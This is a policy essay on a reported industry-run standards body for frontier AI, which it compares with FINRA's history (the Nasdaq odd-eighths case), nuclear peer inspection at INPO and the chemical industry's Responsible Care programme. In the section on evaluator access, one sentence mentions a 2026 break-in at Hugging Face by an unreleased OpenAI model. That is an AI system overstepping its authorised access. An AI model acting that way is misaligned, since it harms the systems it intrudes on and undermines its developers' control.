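Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI quickly expressed support, and Musk, who runs xAI, called the proposal a good starting point for discussion. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations.

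The White House reportedly drafted an executive order for a public-private body. Like a different draft shelved in May, it stalled. The public account comes mainly from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, and from articles that summarise it. The summaries stress different causes. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both could be true, since Huang is also an informal adviser to Trump.

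The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李. Congress was moving slowly before the midterm elections, and the three companies went ahead alone.

If this account is right, the labs did not set out to escape federal oversight, which they had asked for. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that in September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was calling on the government to establish formal safety standards and a regulator. Critics can fairly reply that, whatever the labs intended, their body would have no federal supervisor to overrule it, while FINRA, the model for the plan, does have one. Wheeler had warned in July that a process limited to the companies would solve the companies' problems while letting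 governments appear to act.

### What is known about the Standards Authority

The companies have confirmed little except that they are cooperating. OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal in its statement of 15 September, The Straits Times reported. Lehane also confirmed the cooperation, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Sam Altman told a conference the same day that it was "great for our industry" to want to coordinate and to have enough time to work safely, CNA reported. Three days earlier, Hassabis had endorsed an essay in which Amodei called for slower development, and had linked to his own July proposal. The three labs were talking before that essay appeared, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

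Nearly all the more specific details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. These include the body's proposed name, its independence from government and the plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Many outlets repeated the story, but their reports do not count as separate sources, and Stan stated that The Next Web had not verified it independently.

According to these reports, a working group is planning the body's leadership and duties. The Standards Authority would support third-party testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would turn the labs' existing voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice and set qualifications for the people and firms that audit models and labs. It would also develop the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

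The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with more complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. How the two would divide the work was still undecided.

The group considered two former White House officials for its leadership. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before advising the Trump White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, and Arati Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden. The group also considered Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. For science adviser, it considered Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the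 board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, some of the others had not been formally approached, and some may no longer have been in contention.

Barnes and Christiano are serious technical candidates, but each would bring a conflict of interest. Barnes's organization, METR, evaluates models from the labs the body would oversee, and Christiano sits on the board of a foundation tied to one of them. Krishnan would be an odd choice for anyone hoping the body will become a regulator. He told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US medicines regulator. But he may be better placed than most to win over an administration that let the federal version lapse.

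By 5 December 2026 the three companies had apparently not announced a launch, chief executive or charter for the standards body. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that administration officials met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December and discussed the companies' separate accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so they will probably choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists and can decide who is qualified. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that he has said he will give more time to policy.

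### Who would hold the four powers

The table compares Hassabis's proposal, before and after review becomes compulsory, with the body described in the September reports.

| Power | Proposal, voluntary stage | Proposal, compulsory stage | Standards Authority as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rule | The standards body, consulting the labs | The standards body, with its own held-out tests | The Standards Authority, starting from the labs' existing commitments |
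| Runs the test | The standards body, with federal agencies on national security | The same, with help from outside auditors | Outside testers; the Authority's own role is undecided |
| Decides after a failure | The lab, in effect | The standards body; a model that fails cannot enter the US market | Not reported |
| Punishes a breach | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported |

Neither version includes a penalty for a lab that hides a result. Even for the compulsory stage, the only sanction Hassabis mentions is keeping a model out of the market, which punishes a lab for failing a test rather than for being dishonest about it. A private body could expel a member or refuse to certify it, but the lab might not lose much unless a law or a large customer required certification.

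The Standards Authority could still correct some faults in the labs' own frameworks. Common definitions, common rules for reporting incidents and qualified auditors would make it easier to detect when a lab breaks a promise. A single lab would find it harder to relax a rule just as its model approached the limit. But if three labs control the body, they can relax the rule for all three at once. Preventing that depends largely on whether anyone other than the labs can vote on amendments, which is unclear from the reports so far.

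The federal government could take on the two powers that the reported plan leaves open, but in late November its process under the June order was still voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The government can stop a model when it wants to, as it did in June with the export-control directive, but it acted without a published test or settled procedure. An industry body cannot provide either on the government's behalf.

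### Meta's refusal

Zuckerberg rejects joint safety standards altogether. According to ETV Bharat, his company believes that no single body, private or public, should govern AI, and that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Huang similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Both go further than Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who objects only to who writes the common rules.

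Meta's position has some merit, because separate standards cannot shut out a rival and a mistake in one company's tests does not automatically spread to everyone else's. But the labs more or less operated this way from 2023 to 2026, and Meta's record over that period is poor, as its D+ from the Future of Life Institute suggests. Leaving each company responsible for its own products also works badly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

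Meta does take part in some joint efforts, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum and a signatory of the White House accord. Each signatory aims to have a committee of its own board review compliance, which is easier to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view than a shared body would be.

The organisers of the Standards Authority did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, 李 reported, although the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. If the standards do not bind Meta, the members bear costs that a large competitor avoids, which is a reason they have cited before for loosening their rules. If the standards do bind Meta, it must follow rules written by three of its competitors. Some people in the industry already fear that open-source developers will end up in that position. A public supervisor would at least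 let them appeal to someone the members do not control.

### Five design questions

Nguyen and colleagues published their analysis when a federal supervisor still seemed likely. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the NSA, Elham Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They thought a body modelled on FINRA was a reasonable choice, but argued that its success would depend on five unresolved issues: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Most of these are harder to resolve without a federal supervisor.

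On independence, they compare a lab-funded body with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, but some observers worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly turns away from public priorities. A majority-independent board, Hassabis's main safeguard, may therefore not be enough.

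Unlike a brokers' regulator, the standards body would have to handle national security risks. A test of a frontier model can reveal how to do something dangerous, so the result needs protection, and a body with early access to every lab's models would attract spies. The three want a small group with security clearance to pass on intelligence that would improve the tests, without letting the government write them. They would also set three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings confidential to the lab, and classified details of capabilities. A body without government involvement would struggle to make these arrangements. The Standards Authority might also cover different models from the government, because the NSA sets a classified threshold under the June order and the Authority would choose its own.

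Allied governments will hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies fund, and the American public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allies and public-interest groups and protect funding for work on rights. A broader board would probably be slower, and speed is the body's main advantage over a legislature. They think the delay is worth accepting because American models must also compete in markets where buyers can choose cheaper foreign ones.

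Evaluators currently get access to models at each lab's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The proposed remedy is a single agreement covering several years of funding and model access, so that a lab cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that a lab has not deployed. Hassabis's review covers models shortly before release and would miss some earlier accidents, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. To keep skilled evaluators, the three recommend stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from using the job as a step toward employment at a lab.

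Nguyen and colleagues' doubts about measurement are their most direct challenge to Hassabis's design. The science of testing frontier models is not settled. Benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the top, evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as a developer changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify processes and continuous monitoring, and would state plainly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Hassabis's quarterly revisions would help with outdated benchmarks, but a test before release would still assess only one version of a model at one date.

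Their main structural remedy is to divide the work into three functions and keep them apart in both organisation and funding:

- **Specification** means defining "safe" and "tested". No money from AI companies should pay for this.
- **Infrastructure** means shared testing tools that make different evaluators' results comparable. The labs could fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
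- **Evaluation** means running the tests. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest should do this, for example RAND, which has long done classified research, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit with expertise in civil and political rights.

This division answers Hassabis's case for industry funding fairly well, because most of the costs he has in mind are for infrastructure and evaluation. Writing definitions takes experts and time but comparatively little computing, so a government or foundation could plausibly afford it. However, the plan names no source for the neutral money and is vague about who pays the evaluators. People who write specifications without running tests may also ask for things that nobody can yet measure.

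ARI, an advocacy group, agrees that the labs' expertise should inform the rules, but it wants a government authority to set them and make them mandatory. Nguyen and colleagues are less strict. They would accept a coalition of research, civil-society and measurement organisations that drafts the design with the labs and the government, and they insist only that the industry cannot be its own neutral convener.

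In the reported plan, however, the three labs are convening and designing the Standards Authority themselves. It would write the standards and decide who is qualified to audit against them. If the working group leaves testing to others, evaluation will be separate, but the labs' own body would still control specification, the function that Nguyen and colleagues most want to keep free of the companies' money.

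## FINRA, the model for the labs' plan

Demis Hassabis proposed FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, as the model for his standards body, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Defenders of the labs' plan can cite FINRA as a large regulator that an industry funds and helps to run. But FINRA's predecessor did nothing for years while its members kept trading costs artificially high for their customers, and critics can cite that record against the plan.

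### How brokers regulate themselves

Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 to regulate over-the-counter trading, in which dealers buy and sell securities directly rather than on an exchange. The industry organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under the Act a year later. In 2007 the NASD took over part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory work and became FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and its 1996 report on the NASD explained how federal law limits such associations. An association's rules must aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they may not fix minimum profits or discriminate unfairly among customers or dealers. The association must also give a fair hearing to any firm that it disciplines or refuses to admit.

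Brokerage firms must in practice belong to FINRA, because a firm that it expels has to stop trading securities. At the end of 2025 FINRA had about 3,700 employees overseeing some 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That year it conducted 970 routine examinations of firms, chosen by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It imposed $77.6 million in fines, ordered firms to repay customers $17.1 million, barred 187 people from the industry, and expelled one firm.

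Members' regulatory fees supply most of FINRA's operating revenue, which came to $1.66 billion in 2025. The rest comes from charges for services and from contracts, mainly with exchanges and other regulators. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets staff pay, so its employees have no financial reason to punish people. In 2025 it gave its members $150 million in rebates, nearly twice what it imposed in fines. It did so because it aims to break even and heavy trading had brought in more fees than it expected, but the rebates still show that firms gain directly when their regulator spends less.

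Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, but member firms have a large role. They hold seats on the board and on advisory committees, and their representatives help judge some disciplinary cases.

### One rule, from draft to penalty

In the 1990s the NASD required dealers to report each trade on the Nasdaq stock market within 90 seconds, so that investors could see current prices. Today, FINRA's staff would propose a rule like this, and member firms would give their views on it. FINRA's board would then vote on the proposal, as it did on three others in December 2025. Next, FINRA would file it with the SEC, which publishes proposed rules for public comment and can refuse to approve them.

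The SEC can stop a rule at this stage without formally rejecting it. In March 1994 the NASD filed a proposal for a trading system called N*PROVE, which would have given dealers 15 seconds to turn down small orders that the existing system executed automatically. The SEC questioned whether customers' orders could be matched without a dealer in between, and how the NASD would make dealers honour their quoted prices. The NASD eventually withdrew the proposal. The SEC can also act quickly. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) records that on 10 April 1996 the NASD filed a plan to reorganise itself, which the SEC temporarily approved the next day.

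Once the 90-second rule was in force, FINRA's examiners would check firms' records against their trade reports. If they found late reports, FINRA could bring a case before a hearing panel. A firm that lost could appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. Appeals protect firms from a regulator that is too harsh, but no firm appeals because its regulator was too lenient. To address leniency, the SEC has a separate power to punish the self-regulator for failing to enforce its rules. Before 1975, the SEC could do little except cancel the self-regulator's registration or write new rules, and it rarely acted.

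Review by the SEC can be slow. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026). The SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing and second appeal took two more. The Alliance, a litigation group, wants the courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers, so it has reason to choose a bad case, but ten years is still a long time to settle sanctions of about $70,000.

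### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, American stock prices moved in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, which the NASD both owned and regulated, several competing dealers in each stock quoted a bid, at which they would buy, and a higher ask, at which they would sell. An investor who bought a stock and then sold it paid the gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the inside spread. On 1,000 shares, a spread of a quarter instead of an eighth cost the investor an extra $125.

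*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the inside spread cannot be smaller than a quarter of a dollar. Neither differences in trading activity nor the theory that traders use fewer prices to simplify bargaining explained the pattern. It looked like collusion because the average Nasdaq stock had eleven dealers, and if they were acting independently, at least one should have offered a price an eighth better than the others'.

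Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. The news coverage may not have been the only cause, because a senior NASD official had met dealers on 24 May and urged them to narrow their spreads. Either way, the costs of dealing in these stocks can hardly have halved in a week, so the old spreads were probably wider than those costs required.

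*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offered a rival explanation based on preference trading. Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer, who filled them at the best price on the market even if another dealer was quoting it, so a dealer who improved a quote might not win much extra business. That explains why dealers had little reason to compete on price, but not why some of them harassed colleagues who did.

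### What the SEC found

The SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, and its staff went through thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. Dealers testified to an unwritten rule that a dealer whose own bid and ask in a stock were three quarters of a dollar or more apart should quote only in even eighths. Quotes in more than 80 percent of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier, over 3,200 of them, followed the convention.

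Dealers who broke the convention of avoiding odd-eighth quotes got complaints by phone, and some rivals refused to trade with them. Others objected because dealers filled their own customers' orders at the best price on Nasdaq, so one dealer's better quote reduced everyone's profit. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what most customers paid, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally.

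Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an express agreement among all the dealers. Senior traders taught the convention to junior ones, and many regarded it as professional ethics. A trader with 35 years in the business testified that the convention was older than his career. The critics' case against lab-run standards doesn't depend on a conspiracy, because people who work closely together can come to treat a practice that suits them all as good professional conduct.

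The NASD knew about the convention and the telephone calls by June 1990, when its Trading Committee, which consisted largely of dealers, discussed them and left the matter to a trade association. Two years later a senior official described the peer pressure in a memorandum to the NASD's executives and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices, but the NASD still did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study became public, the NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit them. One agreement with an outside economist let it prevent publication of his research for $1,000.

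The dealers also influenced enforcement. In 1994 they reported at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. Yet that year the NASD brought only three formal cases for bad trade reporting against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It devoted substantial resources to pursuing small firms that made heavy use of its automatic system for small orders, which the dealers disliked. A New York committee of mostly dealer-firm employees delayed membership applications from such firms and imposed restrictions that the NASD's rules did not allow. The dealers' conduct thus fits both senses of "cartel", since they restricted competition among themselves and obstructed newcomers.

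This all happened under the supervision of the SEC, which had ample legal powers and accepted part of the responsibility. A 1963 study for the SEC had already warned that competition among over-the-counter dealers might be less real than it appeared. Academics, journalists and people who sued the dealers did much to expose the problem, and the SEC used its legal powers to prove it.

### The reforms and the later record

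The SEC censured the NASD in 1996. That year the NASD reorganised to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board, where members had always held the majority. It also separated its regulatory arm from the Nasdaq market, which it later sold. As part of the settlement, committees of members lost the power to decide whether staff could bring a disciplinary case, and professional hearing officers took over running hearings. The NASD agreed to record every order in detail, ban retaliation against dealers who competed, and apply uniform standards to applicants. It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

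The SEC had also proposed rules that would make dealers show the public any better prices they quoted on private systems, and display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes. These rules addressed the convention more directly than any change to the board, because they made secret pricing harder. But Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence that dealers still engaged in anticompetitive practices after the reforms. They argued that letting dealers quote anonymously would help, since nobody can retaliate against an unknown rival.

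Critics still accuse FINRA of leniency. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that qualified. InvestmentNews reported in *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) that, by a law firm's count, FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22 percent in 2025, to 431. The unused label is stronger evidence of leniency than this decline, which better behaviour by firms could also explain.

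### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Some firms make the opposite complaint, that a private company should not have such powers. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. It ordered Alpine to repay more than $2.3 million and to stop. A year later FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of that order, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine was already suing FINRA. It invoked the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may use government power only if a public authority supervises it.

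In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably succeed on one narrow claim, that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Notice & Comment's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* explains that expulsion, unlike a fine, forces a firm to close its securities business, which a later victory at the SEC cannot undo. Judge Millett, writing for the court, left open the larger questions about FINRA's constitutionality. Judge Walker would have halted the whole proceeding because, in his view, FINRA exercises significant government power throughout, not only when it expels a member.

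FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews fast-track expulsions before they take effect. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The Court may have agreed with the Justice Department that a dispute over a preliminary order was the wrong case for settling such questions, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). A district judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit in April 2026, reasoning that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's power to impose fines through its own disciplinary process (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

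These rulings probably don't affect a purely voluntary AI standards body, because a lab that ignores it breaks no law. They would matter if developers had to pass its tests to sell a model in the United States, as Hassabis suggests. A lab or open-weight developer shut out of the market could then make much the same argument as Alpine, and the body would need a public agency able to review the exclusion before it took effect. The Standards Authority, as reported, has no such agency behind it, so it could advise and certify but probably could not gain FINRA's kind of power without public supervision.

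### How far the comparison holds

FINRA's 3,200 members have conflicting interests. In the 1990s, small firms' complaints about the dealers helped lead to the SEC's inquiry. A body of three labs would have fewer dissenters, and if they shared its costs equally, one departure would remove a third of its budget. But outsiders can watch three companies more closely than 3,200. The labs also compete fiercely, but the dealers were supposed to be competing as well.

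A brokerage firm cannot leave FINRA and stay in business, so FINRA can impose a fine that the firm resents. A voluntary body has to consider whether the member will quit rather than pay.

Misconduct is also easier to measure in brokerage. A trade report is late after 90 seconds, and FINRA calculates what a firm owes a customer from the customer's actual loss. There is no comparable measure of how much help a model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon. FINRA also deals mostly with what firms and brokers have already done, whereas Hassabis's body would have to judge before release what a model might do, much as a medicines regulator does with a new drug.

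Outsiders could catch the dealers because the quotes left a record. Outside researchers have no equivalent record of unreleased models or the tests labs run on them. For an AI version of FINRA, the exact number of public board members probably matters less than publishing enough results for outsiders to notice a suspicious pattern.

The most serious difference between FINRA and the labs' plan is that the plan has no supervisor. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the White House's version would have placed the body under the SEC. The SEC knows little about frontier models, but much of its work in 1996 required no such technical knowledge. It obtained recordings and internal memoranda, established who had known what, and forced a change in who held power. Without a supervisor, that work would fall to journalists, who cannot issue subpoenas, and to courts and legislators.

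Defenders can accept all this and still argue that FINRA's expertise and funding are worth copying. In the same report that criticised the NASD, the SEC wrote that self-regulation offers expertise and speed, adds to the government's resources, and allows private bodies to set ethical standards higher than the law requires. No single member could build FINRA's surveillance systems, and they cost taxpayers nothing. Industry funding also suits an administration that doesn't want to license AI models. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model for AI but thinks it may be the closest thing available under the present government. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

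The argument about funding is sound but incomplete, because brokers' fees are mandatory. FINRA has to file any change in its fees with the SEC, and a firm that wants to keep trading cannot avoid them by leaving. A standards body that depended on voluntary contributions would also get its money from the industry, but without FINRA's security of income. A law imposing a levy on frontier developers would come closer to FINRA's funding, and it would not require giving the labs control of the rules.

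Expertise is also valuable, and FINRA gets it through consultation, committees and hearing panels while public governors hold the majority on its board. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sees the practical case for starting with a voluntary body, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet its standards and a precise plan for making it mandatory. The audits address conflicts of interest, which expertise alone cannot fix. The dealers on the Trading Committee in 1990 knew exactly how the Nasdaq pricing convention worked, but they also profited from it.

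## Self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

Nuclear power and chemicals are closer than brokerage to what people fear from frontier AI, because one accident can kill people who never dealt with the company, whereas brokers mostly put their customers' money at risk. After a disaster, each industry set up a programme to police itself. The nuclear programme is probably the best evidence for self-regulation, while critics draw much of their evidence from the chemical one.

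### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and President Carter called on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. INPO's leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that they would do so, though they preferred the phrase "benchmarks of excellence", according to the NRC's record of the meeting.

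The utilities had a selfish reason to act, because another accident at any plant might have closed them all. The country could have given up nuclear power and made its electricity from other fuels. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes that idea as its theme and concludes that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety.

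INPO writes performance objectives with the utilities and sends a team to each plant about every two years to assess its staff, equipment, procedures and management. Many of the assessors work for other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Dues from INPO's members supplied most of its $81.6 million budget in 2007.

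INPO grades each plant from one (best) to five (worst). At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives every utility's grade by name, starting with the best. One chief executive told Rees that those at the bottom felt "rather uneasy to say the least", and called the method "management by embarrassment". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes this account and reports general agreement that the chief executives' involvement is the main reason INPO works. The method does get their attention. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his two Cook reactors, but was less clear about his coal-fired units.

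At first INPO sent its written evaluations to the whole industry. Rees, who read dozens of them, found that the wording was strangely tactful because chief executives were nervous about how such reports could harm them. INPO later began giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, then its chief executive, said this made discussions more candid. He was defending his own organisation, but the tactful early reports support his claim. Requiring an AI standards body to publish all its findings could likewise lead its inspectors to write less.

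INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. Its best-known success came in the 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's inspectors reported that managers were unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the next evaluation was still poor. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted. But the board was also under pressure from the NRC, which had ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty.

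INPO's last resort is to suspend a member. It had never done so by 2007, but a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, checks INPO's evaluations for anything that might make a plant uninsurable, so INPO's grades have some financial effect even though they are not published.

INPO's governance would fail most tests of independence. Its founders considered appointing outside directors but decided that the utilities would not accept such a board as legitimate. In 2007, all 14 directors were chief executives or presidents of member utilities, and outsiders served only on an advisory council. If INPO did work, a self-regulator does not always need a board with an independent majority, like FINRA's, at least when each member has good reason to fear the others' mistakes.

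### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of the power it could have and shut down automatically six times a year. INPO reported that by 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Collective radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

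INPO's contribution to this is much harder to determine, because every utility with a nuclear plant joined at the start and stayed, so there are no non-members to compare with. Taylor and Wolak cite a statistical study which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell significantly after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants with the worst records. We would expect this pattern if embarrassment pushed the worst performers to improve, but poor performers often improve anyway, and the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident.

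Other changes also made plants more reliable. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 in about 2012, so experienced operators ran more of the plants. Some state regulators began to reward utilities for high output, and wholesale electricity markets later had a similar effect. Taylor and Wolak still call INPO a major factor in the improvement, which is plausible given INPO's attention to the weakest plants. But they do not separate INPO's effect from the effects of these other changes.

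Most of these figures also measure reliability, which is only loosely related to the risk of a catastrophe. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly degraded reactor vessel head. INPO, which had by then been evaluating plants for more than twenty years, blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry.

### Responsible Care

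In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

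The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. But companies set their own targets. One code required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association threatened to expel persistent offenders but never expelled anyone.

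Unlike INPO, Responsible Care left many companies outside, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It took the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

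Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The firm-level gap in improvement was 0.045 a year, where one unit is roughly one standard deviation in plants' emissions. This gap was small but statistically significant until King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their results are therefore better evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm.

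The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved, although its founders did not intend this effect.

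Firms also choose whether to join, which can distort the comparison in either direction. A firm that struggles to cut pollution may join for help, and one that was about to cut it anyway may join for the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting a firm's membership partly from the circumstances of its other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but the company has no new reason to cut pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

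Their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found no reduction on average and increases only in some versions of the analysis, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it cheaper for the same firm to clean up another. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate probably makes Responsible Care look better than it was.

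Membership did appear to reduce accidents, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. When members' plants were instead matched with similar non-member plants, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents prevented.

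A plausible explanation is that an accident injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members may have followed the codes where doing so served their own interests. AI labs' incentives are similarly divided. A lab loses customers if its model deletes their files, but it suffers only a small part of the harm if a stranger uses the model to make a weapon.

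### Adding outside certification

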